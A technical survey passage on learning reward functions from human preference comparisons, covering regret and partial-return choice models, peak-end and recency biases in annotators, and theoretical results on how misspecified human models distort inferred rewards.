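Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the regret model without computing optimal values or learning a reward. It assumes that the best policy maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, whose strength is $\alpha$. With this bonus, the best policy satisfies $\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $A^*$ now includes the bonus, so the advantage of an action is $\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$. Substituting this into the regret model gives

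$$P(h \succ h') = \sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_t \log \pi^*(a_t\mid s_t) - \alpha\sum_t\log\pi^*(a'_t\mid s'_t)\Big).$$

Training adjusts a policy until these probabilities fit people's choices. For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the policy gives the two actions in the first segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and the two in the second segment 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.4 and 0.1, so the predicted odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the first segment. If people choose the first segment more often than that, training raises the probabilities of its actions relative to those in the second.

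DPO has the same structure. If each segment is a single response to a prompt, and a KL penalty replaces the randomness bonus, the advantage becomes $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which is DPO's implicit reward. Contrastive preference learning extends this approach to behaviour with many steps, but still relies on the regret model's assumption that people can recognise optimal behaviour.

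### Judging an imperfect agent

People may also expect an agent to keep making mistakes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) proposes that people judge actions by the advantage under the policy they expect the agent to follow, rather than under the optimal policy. Suppose a robot can take a path of four steps along a cliff or a safe path of eight steps, each step costs 1, and a fall costs 50. For a robot that never slips, the cliff path is better, at −4 against −8. But a person who expects a 10 percent chance of a fall values the cliff path at −9 and will prefer the safe one. In the paper's study with human participants, their beliefs about the agent's abilities affected their preferences.

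Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also doubt that people know the optimal policy. In their model, people add up the rewards for every step of a segment but the last, and judge the last step by how well they expect the current policy to do from there on. This requires less knowledge than regret does, because someone watching an agent can extrapolate from what it is doing. The model allows people's estimates to be off by up to a fixed amount.

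This assumption affects how long segments should be. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error in judging the future counts for 96 percent of its full size after a segment of five steps, but only 61 percent after 50. Longer segments therefore reduce the effect of misjudgments, but annotators can compare fewer of them in the same viewing time, which makes the estimates noisier. In a simulated robot task, the best segment length increased with the annotation budget. Assmus and colleagues generated all the preferences by computer, so their results don't show whether people judge segments this way. They cite the delivery experiment on that question.

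### Whole responses and longer conversations

For complete responses to a single prompt, partial return and regret make the same predictions. The responses start from the same prompt, adding given words to a text always produces the same result, and nothing follows the end of a response. The regret of a response is therefore the optimal value of the prompt minus the response's reward. In the earlier example, scores of 1.5, 1 and 0 give regrets of 0, 0.5 and 1.5. The differences between responses are unchanged in size because the value of the prompt cancels. Bootstrapped return also reduces to the reward if people expect nothing to follow the response.

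In other settings, developers can make the partial return and regret models agree more closely by showing people complete episodes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, compare whole trajectories instead of segments for this reason. Partial return and regret coincide exactly only if both trajectories also start in the same state and chance plays no role. Whole trajectories can also take too long to judge. Assmus and colleagues give the example of car journeys that last for hours.

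Reward and advantage differ again when a response is one turn in a longer conversation. If a request is ambiguous, asking a clarifying question may be worth little in itself but lead to a much better answer later. Knox and colleagues (2024) note that chatbot developers usually train the model to maximise the score of each response separately, as if the conversation ended there. This is short-sighted if the score is a reward, and they find no justification for it. But if people judge by regret, the score is an advantage, and picking the response with the highest advantage at every turn is optimal for the whole conversation. This would help explain why the standard method works well, but the explanation requires annotators to anticipate how a conversation would continue.

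*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an incomplete chain of reasoning by where it is likely to lead, even when it has not yet earned any reward. If only the final answer to a mathematics problem earned a reward, two half-finished solutions would have the same partial return, but a person who could see that one had gone wrong would still prefer the other.

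## How do peaks, endings and short-sightedness bias the reward?

The usual models of how people judge a clip, whether based on partial return or regret, add up one number per step and weight every step equally. But people looking back on an experience give some moments more weight than others. According to the peak-end rule, their overall judgment depends mostly on the most intense moment and the final one. Two related findings are duration neglect (the length of an experience hardly matters) and recency (later moments count more than earlier ones).

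### Longer pain, better memory

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 students to hold one hand in painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still uncomfortable. Half the students did the longer trial first. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, even though it included the same 60 seconds of pain plus 30 seconds of further discomfort.

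The students also reported their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra half-minute, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. Most students knew which trial had lasted longer but did not use this knowledge when choosing. In a repeat of the experiment without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

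An earlier study that Kahneman and colleagues describe is more relevant to reward learning, because its participants, like annotators, judged something they did not experience themselves. They saw a series of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes, and judged the whole episode. The highest and the last rating together explained 94 percent of the variation in their judgments, and adding duration explained only 3 percent more. Participants judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8.

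Because the two series differ by a single step, a fit that adds up rewards can explain this last preference only by giving a discomfort of 4 a positive reward. An agent trained on that reward would prolong mild discomfort instead of ending it.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, strongly supports the peak-end rule. The correlation between peak-end scores and overall judgments was 0.58, while duration had essentially no effect. But the average over all moments predicted overall judgments about as well as the peak and end did. For segments of equal length, the average is the partial return divided by a constant, so the meta-analysis does not show that partial return is a poor score for such segments. Tully and Meyvis (2016), whom the meta-analysis cites, also dispute the role of endings, arguing that people do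 not inherently give them extra weight.

### Three ways to score a segment

Let a segment have $H$ steps with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_H$, none of them negative. A simple version of the peak-end rule scores it as

$$\tfrac12\big(\max_t r_t + r_H\big).$$

For recency, the score is a weighted sum $\sum_t w_t r_t$ whose weights $w_t$ grow towards the end of the clip. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used $w_t=\gamma^{H-t}$ with $\gamma=0.9$ to simulate a "myopic" teacher, an artificial annotator with this bias. Unlike the discount factor in reinforcement learning, this $\gamma$ shrinks earlier rewards instead of later ones.

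| Step rewards | Sum | Peak-end score | Myopic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3 | 8.1 |
| 0, 0, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5, 0, 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 5 | 13.6 |

People pick the first clip over the second 98 percent of the time if they choose by partial return with a logistic link, but they pick the second 88 percent of the time if they choose by peak-end score.

Suppose annotators follow the peak-end rule and compare these two clips with each other and with a clip whose steps are all worth 0. The usual model of summed rewards can match their choices exactly, but only by assigning rewards of 0, 1 and 5 to steps that are really worth 0, 3 and 5. A single step worth 5 then outweighs three steps worth 3 each. An agent trained on these learned rewards, given the choice between collecting 3 at every step and repeating the pattern 0, 0, 5, will choose the pattern, because its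 learned reward averages 1.67 per step and the steady option's averages 1. The true averages are 1.67 for the pattern and 3 for the steady option.

The myopic teacher still prefers 3, 3, 3, because giving each step 0.9 times the weight of the next makes little difference over three steps. In segments of 50 steps, which Lee and colleagues used for walking tasks, the first step has 0.6 percent of the weight of the last, and the final ten steps carry 65 percent of the weight, so this teacher prefers a clip with ten good steps at the end to one with forty good steps at the start.

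### When recency does little harm

Uneven weights need not bias the learned reward. Suppose that every order of the same steps is equally likely to appear in the data. Each step then has the same chance of appearing in each position, so the average score over all orders is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t w_t r_t\Big] = \bar w\sum_t r_t, \qquad \bar w = \frac1H\sum_t w_t.$$

On average, people's score is the partial return multiplied by a constant, which has the same effect as a change of temperature. The order of the steps moves individual scores above or below this average, with variance

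$$\frac{1}{H-1}\sum_t (w_t-\bar w)^2\,\sum_t (r_t-\bar r)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the segment. A reward model that only adds up rewards cannot represent the effect of order, so this variation acts as noise.

The noise can be large. If step rewards are independent and normally distributed, the myopic teacher picks the clip with the higher partial return in 71 percent of pairs of 50-step clips and 80 percent of pairs of 25-step clips. More comparisons can average out most of this noise, but a small distortion remains because clips with varied rewards have more noise than clips with steady rewards. For example, suppose the weights on two steps are 0.5 and 1.5. A clip with rewards 1 and 1 always scores 2, while a clip with rewards 2 and 0 scores 1 or 3, depending on the order. The log-odds of choosing the steady clip over a clip worth 0 are 2. For the varied clip, they are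 1.67 if both orders are equally common.

The learned reward can rank states wrongly even when each state appears equally often in every position. Suppose an agent always cycles through states A, B and C, which are worth 0, 1 and 2, and people judge two-step clips by the last step alone. The clips A–B, B–C and C–A then score 1, 2 and 0. Summed rewards can reproduce the differences between these scores only if A, B and C get rewards of 0, 2 and 1, which puts B above C. This happens because B always precedes C and gets credit for C's value.

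The bias is more direct when certain states always come late. If a state appears only in position $t$, fitting summed rewards gives it $w_t$ times its true reward. Suppose a cooking robot always washes vegetables in the first step of a three-step clip and serves the food in the last. Annotators weight the steps 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If washing is worth 3 and serving is worth 2, their fitted rewards are 1.5 and 3. A robot with time for only one of the two would skip the washing. Held-out comparisons of similar clips would again show no error.

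The amount of recency bias therefore depends on how developers cut the clips. When clips start at random points in a long, repetitive behaviour, such as walking, most states appear in every position, whereas complete episodes always show the beginning first and the outcome last. Showing complete episodes can bring partial return and regret closer together, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intended, but it can also increase the effect of recency bias on the reward.

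### Why mixing the order does not remove a peak

A peak score does not depend on the order of the steps, so shuffling them cannot average out its effect. How much a step adds to the peak depends on the rest of the clip. A step worth 3 raises the peak by 3 if every other step is worth 0, but adds nothing if another step is worth 5. A second step worth 5 would also add nothing to that clip. No fixed reward per step can reproduce these differences.

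The fit is therefore a compromise that depends on which steps tend to occur together. Suppose people judge three-step clips by the peak alone, and each step is independently worth 0, 3 or 5 with equal probability. A least-squares fit of summed rewards to the peak scores then gives each step value a reward equal, up to an additive constant, to the average peak of clips in which a particular step, such as the first, has that value.

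| True reward of the step | 0 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average peak of the clip | 3.78 | 4.11 | 5.00 |

The learned rewards rank the steps correctly but space them wrongly. A step worth 3 is 60 percent of the way from the worst step to the best, but its learned reward is 27 percent of the way. An agent trained on these rewards would rather alternate between 0 and 5, with a learned average of 4.39, than collect 3 at every step, even though the true average of alternating is only 2.5. Longer clips make the distortion worse. With ten steps, nearly every clip contains a 5, so the fit hardly distinguishes a step worth 3 from one worth 0.

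Duration neglect also causes a problem when clips differ in length. People who neglect duration are indifferent between three steps worth 3 each and six steps worth 3 each, and summed rewards can match this only if the extra steps earn nothing. Many experiments avoid the problem by comparing only clips of equal length, as Lee and colleagues did. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) score each clip by the mean of its step rewards. This removes the effect of length but still gives every step in a clip the same weight.

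### The simulated myopic teacher

*B-Pref* was an early attempt to test reward learning systematically against imperfect annotators. Lee and colleagues simulated six teachers on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. One teacher always preferred the segment with the higher partial return, and each of the others differed from it in one way, such as short-sightedness, random choice or a 10 percent error rate. The learning algorithms used the usual unweighted sum and had no information about which teacher supplied the labels.

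Both algorithms often performed poorly with the teachers who chose randomly or made mistakes. The paper plots results for the myopic teacher but does not discuss them. Later work, such as *RIME* (2024), has continued to use the myopic teacher as a simulated annotator in tests.

These experiments can show how an algorithm performs under an assumed form of recency, but not whether people behave that way. With a value of 0.9, about the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry half the weight. Lee and colleagues chose this value for the simulation and did not estimate it from human choices.

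### Learning the weights from people's choices

Another approach is to learn from people's choices how much each step counts. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the partial return with

$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t,$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ can depend on the whole clip. A neural network learns both. Because the weights can respond to what happens in a clip, the model can represent recency and can also approximate a peak rule by giving most of the weight to the best step.

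The researchers themselves labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of clips per dataset, then trained agents on the learned rewards. The table shows average scores over eight runs, scaled so that an expert scores about 100 on the first two groups of tasks. For the robot arm, it shows the success rate as a percentage.

| Tasks | True task reward | Equal weights, current step only | Equal weights, with history | Preference Transformer |
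|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

In the example maze clips that Kim and colleagues analyse, the learned weights spiked when the agent turned towards the goal or flipped over. This is consistent with people paying more attention to critical moments, but we can't tell from the scores how much the uneven weights contributed. The equal-weight model with history used a different kind of network, so comparing it with the Preference Transformer doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting. The Preference Transformer also did well with a simulated annotator who weighted all steps equally, so uneven weights can't explain all of its performance.

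The human labels often disagreed with the simulated annotator's. In Kim and colleagues' example, the person considered the direction the agent was heading, which the simulated annotator did not account for. Such a judgment may have nothing to do with memory or attention, since people who judge by regret also care where a clip leads.

Learned weights are also hard to interpret because choices depend only on the product $w_t\hat r_t$, so a step with weight 0.5 and reward 2 has the same effect as one with weight 0.25 and reward 4. If weights depend only on position, the data can separate weight from reward when the same state appears in several positions. This is impossible for a state that always comes last, which is also the case where recency biases an ordinary fit most directly. When weights can depend on the whole clip, the separation is even less certain and depends partly on the design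 of the network.

Kim and colleagues trained their agents on $\hat r_t$ without the weights. This corrects the bias if a high weight means only that a moment caught the annotator's attention. But if the moment was more important, as when a robot falls over, dropping the weight discards part of what the annotator wanted.

### Looping videos and interrupted robots

The way annotators see a clip may also affect how they weight it. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) describes summed rewards as a mathematical convenience without good psychological evidence. Bewley and Lecue expected the peak-end rule to be a particular risk with video because viewers experience it over time, unlike a static plot. They therefore showed the two clips side by side on an endless loop, with no time limit, so that participants could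 review every part. They hoped this would "partially mitigate" the effect but did not measure whether it did. Looping makes the last step less prominent, but an intense moment still stands out on each replay.

Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested two hypotheses about how people judge a robot arm's behaviour before they correct it. The experiment analysed 876 corrections from 120 participants, who could interrupt the robot as it picked up and placed objects. One hypothesis was that the robot's behaviour seems steadily worse to the person until they intervene. The other, inspired by the peak-end rule, was that it seems to improve up to a peak and then get worse.

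Wang turned each hypothesis into comparisons between successive moments and fitted a value function to them. In tests across several settings, the steady-decline model predicted the time remaining until an intervention with an average error of 0.94 seconds, against 1.11 seconds for the peak-and-drop model. It also inferred the person's goal more accurately, with a KL divergence of 0.16 against 0.24. These results are evidence against the peak-and-drop account of why people step in, but only weak evidence about the peak-end rule, which concerns how people judge an experience once it is over. The peak-and-drop model was also harder to fit because it had to estimate when each peak occurred.

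Few studies have directly measured how people weight the steps of a segment. In most research on the peak-end rule, people report their own feelings, often over minutes or hours, while Christiano and colleagues' contractors watched clips of one to two seconds. Within machine learning, the rule has influenced the labelling of emotions more than reward learning. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule to design a tool with which video game players label their own emotional state only around predicted turning points, while software fills in the rest. In a study with 25 participants, the tool reduced mental effort without lowering label quality, but the study did not test how people judge an agent's behaviour.

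Long transcripts of AI agents at work differ from both clips and painful experiences. Their length varies, so duration neglect could matter, and the result always comes last, so recency could give it too much weight relative to the steps that led to it. But a reader can reread earlier steps instead of relying on memory. There is little or no published evidence on how annotators weight the steps of such transcripts, so it is unclear which of these effects is stronger.

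## Do results about learning from demonstrations carry over to comparisons?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations instead of comparisons. It also needs a model of human behaviour, which here gives the actions a person would take for any given reward. Researchers have proved more about wrong models of demonstrators than about wrong models of annotators, and some of their theorems also cover comparisons.

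### When a wrong model gives the right reward

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a model of behaviour as a function that turns a reward into data. Let $f$ be the model an algorithm assumes and $g$ the way people really behave. If the true reward is $R^*$, the algorithm observes $g(R^*)$ and, with unlimited data, settles on a reward $R_H$ for which

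$$f(R_H) = g(R^*).$$

The model $f$ is robust to $g$ if every such $R_H$ is equivalent to $R^*$, $f$ leads to an equivalent reward when $f$ is correct, and $f$ can reproduce any data that $g$ generates.

Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they have the same policy order. Skalse and Abate prove that only three kinds of change, alone or combined, preserve the policy order: multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping, and redistributing reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. In the earlier lottery example, buying a ticket earns −0.9 on average, so assigning −0.9 to both winning and losing preserves the order. So $f$ preserves the policy order if and only if people behave as $f$ predicts for a version of their true reward altered only in these ways.

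Skalse and Abate apply this to three common models of demonstrators. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model assumes that people take an action with probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\tau}$, so they take better actions more often. It finds the correct optimal policies whenever the most common action in each state is the best one, but it preserves the policy order only if the sole error is in the temperature $\tau$. The maximum-entropy model assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, and it preserves the policy order only if the sole error is in the size of the bonus. None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong description of how actions affect the environment.

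The result about discount factors compares the inferred and true rewards under one common discount factor, which makes it less damaging than it sounds. If an algorithm fits an otherwise correct Boltzmann model with a wrong discount factor, then trains an agent in the same environment with the same wrong factor, the agent still learns the demonstrator's best actions. The error matters when somebody uses the inferred reward with another discount factor or in another environment.

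### What comparisons determine

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows what comparisons reveal when the choice model is right, the data are unlimited and the temperature is known. This is a useful starting point for asking what happens when the model is wrong. The table leaves out steps that can never occur, about which no data source gives much information.

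| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of segments | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same value at every starting state |
| Noiseless comparisons of segments | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except the order and sign of step rewards |
| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries over trajectories | The scale, and the same shaping as for complete trajectories |
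| Boltzmann or maximum-entropy demonstrations | Potential shaping and redistribution among outcomes |
| The set of best actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

The result for noisy segments depends on comparing segments of different lengths. If people compare a single step with an empty segment, the log-odds of choosing the step equal its reward divided by the temperature, which gives the reward directly. Comparing segments of equal length can't identify a constant added to the reward for every step, and that constant can change the best policy in a task that ends at a goal. With only equal-length comparisons in such a task, even a correct choice model fails Skalse and Abate's definition.

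Noisy choices can reveal how far apart two options are in value, and choices involving lotteries can reveal this even without noise. Suppose responses A, B and C are worth 1.5, 1 and 0, and a person chooses between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with some probability and C otherwise. Someone who maximises expected reward is indifferent when the chance of A is two thirds, which shows that B's value is two thirds of the way from C's to A's. This inference doesn't depend on a link function, but it does require people to weigh probabilities correctly.

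### Why more information does not make a model robust

Noisy comparisons of segments narrow down the reward more than demonstrations do, but this only helps if the choice model is correct. If the model is wrong, the data can determine a wrong reward just as precisely.

Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 4 and 9, but people judge each response by the square root of its reward. If they compare these impressions with logistic noise, their choices exactly match a Bradley–Terry model with scores of 0, 2 and 3. The model fits perfectly and ranks the best response first, but it can still rank policies incorrectly. A policy that always gives the middle response has an average learned reward of 2, while one that gives the best or the worst response with equal probability averages 1.5. Their true averages are 4 and 4.5, so the model prefers the worse policy.

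An algorithm could use only the response most people prefer and ignore how often they choose each one. The square root would then make no difference, but the data would fit both sets of scores equally well, so the algorithm could not tell which policy is better. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if a wrong model leads to a harmful error, throwing away part of the data never makes the inference reliable, because the algorithm either makes the same error or can no longer rule it out.

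The framework explains why some errors are harmless even with detailed data. An algorithm can infer the scale of the reward from noisy comparisons, but the policy order does not depend on that scale. Assuming the wrong temperature distorts only the inferred scale, so it does not change the policy order. Such harmless errors cannot occur when the data contain no information beyond the policy order.

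A wrong model can reproduce demonstrations exactly more often than it can reproduce comparisons. With four actions in a state, a demonstrator's behaviour has three independent probabilities, and three differences in value can match any such probabilities above zero. Four responses form six pairs, each with its own choice probability, but have only three independent differences in score, so for most errors in a choice model, no reward reproduces people's choices exactly. The choice model is then misspecified in the sense used so far, and Skalse and Abate's definition classes it as not robust. The definition does not measure how bad the fitted reward is. For example, a Bradley–Terry fit to choices with normal noise fails the definition, although it ranks options correctly when annotators compare all pairs equally often.

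### Complete trajectories in a deterministic environment

Joar Skalse has suggested that in deterministic environments, learning from comparisons preserves the order of policies if the choice model is wrong only in its temperature, but not if it is wrong in any other way. He offers this as a sketch, noting that the proof would closely follow the one for Boltzmann demonstrators, and says the general analysis is still open.

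The argument works if people compare complete trajectories with the same starting state $s_0$. Suppose a fitted reward $R_H$ reproduces people's choices and has the same policy order as the true reward. Then $R_H$ must be $c$ times the true reward for some positive $c$, apart from potential shaping and redistribution among outcomes. In a deterministic environment each action has only one outcome, so redistribution affects only steps that never occur. Over a complete trajectory, the shaping terms cancel except for one that depends on the start:

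$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Both trajectories in a pair share this term, so it has no effect on the choice between them. If $G^*$ is the true total reward of a trajectory and $\tau$ the assumed temperature, the log-odds of picking $\xi$ over $\xi'$ are therefore

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{c}{\tau}\big(G^*(\xi)-G^*(\xi')\big).$$

These are the log-odds of a Bradley–Terry model with temperature $\tau/c$, so only the assumed temperature can be wrong. Conversely, a wrong temperature only rescales the reward. The temperature must be the same for every pair, so this result does not cover a mixture of careful and careless annotators.

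The argument also assumes unlimited comparisons of every possible pair and an unrestricted reward model. For choices that no reward can reproduce, it shows only that they fail the definition.

For single responses to a prompt, Xing proves a closely related result. If people pay equal attention to every pair, their attention only changes the temperature, which does no harm. But people may also favor some responses by default, such as concise answers or familiar formats, which adds a bonus to those responses. The Bradley–Terry model can fit these choices exactly, but the reward it learns includes the bonus. For example, if the true scores of A, B and C are 1.5, 1 and 0, a bonus of 0.8 for B's brevity raises its fitted score to 1.8, above A's.

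A similar result holds for best policies. If people usually pick the better of two complete trajectories from the same start, any reward that reproduces their choices must rank all these trajectories correctly. In a deterministic environment, the best policies are those that produce only top-ranked trajectories, so such a reward identifies them even if it gets the sizes of the differences between trajectories wrong.

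Two more recent papers address related questions, but neither supplies the missing general analysis of wrong choice models. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies which rewards lead to the same comparisons and what one can still guarantee despite this ambiguity. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) keeps the logistic choice model and examines what happens when an algorithm has to infer hidden states using an inaccurate model of the environment.

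### Segments and judgments of progress

When people compare segments, as they did in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, errors other than a wrong temperature can also be harmless. If people choose by regret but the reward is fitted as though they chose by partial return, the fit recovers the optimal advantage, which is the true reward altered by potential shaping. The learned reward therefore ranks policies correctly, even though the partial-return model doesn't describe these people's choices at any temperature.

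This is consistent with the argument for complete trajectories, because regret and partial return predict the same choices when both trajectories have the same start and chance plays no role. But it shows that the argument does not extend to segments, or to complete trajectories with different starts. Somebody who makes allowances for a difficult start departs harmlessly from the partial-return model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that using complete trajectories makes it harder to work out which steps account for a person's choice.

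People do not have to know the best policy for this kind of error to be harmless. Suppose they judge a segment by its rewards plus the change in their own estimate $\hat V$ of how promising the situation is:

$$\sum_t r_t + \hat V(s_T) - \hat V(s_0).$$

This is again potential shaping, however inaccurate $\hat V$ is. If someone wrongly thinks that the left side of a grid is close to the goal, the fitted reward gives a robot a bonus for moving left and an equal penalty for moving back. The bonus and penalty cancel by the end of the episode, provided that people expect no further reward after it ends.

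The cancellation happens only if people judge the states the robot actually reaches. Suppose somebody believes that the grid wraps around, as in Marklund and Van Roy's example. If they judge each push against the left edge by where they expected it to lead, every push looks perfect to them, and the fit assigns no loss to a robot that pushes against the edge forever. False beliefs about what actions do can therefore be harmful even when misjudging how promising a state is does no harm.

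Bootstrapped return, which Marklund and colleagues study, is not potential shaping, because it leaves out the value of the first state. Recency and the peak-end rule are not among the three harmless changes either.

Different discount factors can also change how policies rank. Suppose people choose by regret without discounting, and developers train an agent on the learned advantage with a discount factor of 0.9. One policy makes a mistake that loses 1 at the start, and another makes a mistake that loses 1.5 ten steps later. The first policy is better by people's standards, but discounting reduces the second policy's loss to 0.52, so the second ranks higher in training. The best policies still rank first, because only they lose nothing at any step.

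If the environment involves chance, another harmless error is to redistribute reward among an action's possible outcomes. For example, if people judge the decision to buy a lottery ticket and ignore whether it wins, fitting a reward based on partial return assigns −0.9 to both winning and losing.

Fitting the regret model instead of partial return reintroduces the weaknesses of learning from demonstrations. Like the Boltzmann model, the regret model depends only on optimal advantages, so Skalse and Abate's theorem applies to it. The algorithm therefore needs the right discount factor and an accurate description of the environment. Fitting partial return to fully visible segments uses no description of the environment.

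### Small errors in the model

A model of human behaviour will never be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a pessimistic and an optimistic answer for demonstrations. They measure the model's error by KL divergence and the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

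The pessimistic theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any finite set of demonstrations, the squared error in the reward can exceed half its largest possible value even when the true demonstrator is arbitrarily close to the model in every state. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward parameter determines whether low or high numbers are better. The person prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. If the only demonstration is 1, the algorithm infers that high numbers are better. Narrowing the interval makes the model's error arbitrarily small but does not change this result.

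This exact construction is impossible with comparisons because an annotator has only two possible answers to a given pair, so there can be no narrow spike. If the KL divergence for a pair is 0.01, the predicted probability is off by at most about 7 percentage points. But a model can still be accurate on average over all possible pairs and badly wrong on the few that annotators see.

The optimistic theorem bounds the expected squared error in the reward by $2/c$ times the model's KL divergence. It requires each action's log probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, with curvature at least $c$. Roughly, as a parameter increases, an action that has become less likely cannot become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a 3 by 3 grid, where moving up is best for low and high values of the parameter but not for those in between.

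For comparisons with unlimited data, a bound of the same form has a short proof. Let the reward be a weighted sum of features with true weights $\theta^*$, let $z$ be the difference in features between two responses, and let $\omega$ be the true probability that people pick the first. Write $\mathcal L(\theta)$ for the expected Bradley–Terry loss and $\tilde\theta$ for the weights that minimise it. No prediction can have a lower loss than the true probabilities, so

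$$\mathcal L(\theta^*)-\mathcal L(\tilde\theta) \le \mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\omega\,\|\,\sigma(\theta^*\!\cdot z))\big].$$

If the loss has curvature of at least $c$ between the two sets of weights, the left side is at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. Therefore

$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\omega\,\|\,\sigma(\theta^*\!\cdot z))\big].$$

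The bound holds however people choose, as long as the assumed model satisfies the curvature condition. It also covers choices that no reward reproduces exactly, while Skalse and Abate's definition excludes such choices.

The bound becomes weak when choices are nearly certain, because the logistic function is almost flat there. Suppose annotators compare a single pair of responses and a tenth of their answers are random. If the true difference in reward is 3, the KL divergence is 0.018 and the bound allows a squared error of 0.79, while the actual squared error is 0.52. If the true difference is 6, the KL divergence is 0.11 and the bound allows a squared error of about 90, while the actual squared error is 9.6. The bound is also weak if annotators rarely compare responses that differ in some feature, because the curvature is small in that case too.

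Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the KL divergence for particular biases, but these can be too loose to be useful. Their grid experiments use five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the demonstrator's own discount factor is 0.97, the formula guarantees only that the KL divergence is below 500.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds, simulated demonstrators either underestimated the risk of slipping or were short-sighted. In a game about landing a spacecraft, they either misjudged the engines or had not finished learning the task. Small errors in the model of the demonstrator consistently led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also trained a policy to imitate 10 people playing the landing game, who tended to crash because they did not allow for gravity. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal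 play towards this imitation, the inferred reward became more accurate. In all these tests the algorithm inferred only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so they are weak evidence about rewards with millions of parameters.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Multiplying a reward by 100 moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are very close but rank policies in opposite orders. Their measure removes differences due to shaping, redistribution and scale before comparing two rewards. It ranges from 0, when the rewards rank policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite.

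By this measure, the worst possible error can occur under any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, however slightly people's behaviour differs from the model's predictions. The same problem arises with comparisons. If people pick the better option 50.1 percent of the time in some pairs, a change of 0.2 percentage points can reverse the preference in all of those pairs. This result is compatible with the optimistic bound, because the bound treats two nearly flat rewards as similar, whereas the new measure ignores how flat they are. The problem is serious when annotators are close to guessing, but much less so when most pairs have a clear winner.

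In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) combine these results in a single framework and point out that it can also be used to analyse other kinds of reward learning. Unless noted otherwise, the table applies the results to comparisons that people make by partial return.

| Result for demonstrations | Does it hold for comparisons? |
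|---|---|
| A wrong temperature preserves the policy order | Yes, if the correct model would |
| No other error preserves the policy order | Yes for complete trajectories with one start in a deterministic environment; no for segments, different starts or environments with chance |
| The best policies survive if the best action is the most common | Yes for complete trajectories with one start in a deterministic environment, if people usually pick the better one and some reward reproduces their choices |
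| A model of perfect behaviour tolerates no error | Yes for the policy order, which noiseless comparisons do not determine; no for the best policies in a deterministic environment, since mistakes about inferior trajectories can be harmless |
| The algorithm needs an accurate description of the environment | Yes when fitting regret; no when fitting the partial return of visible segments |
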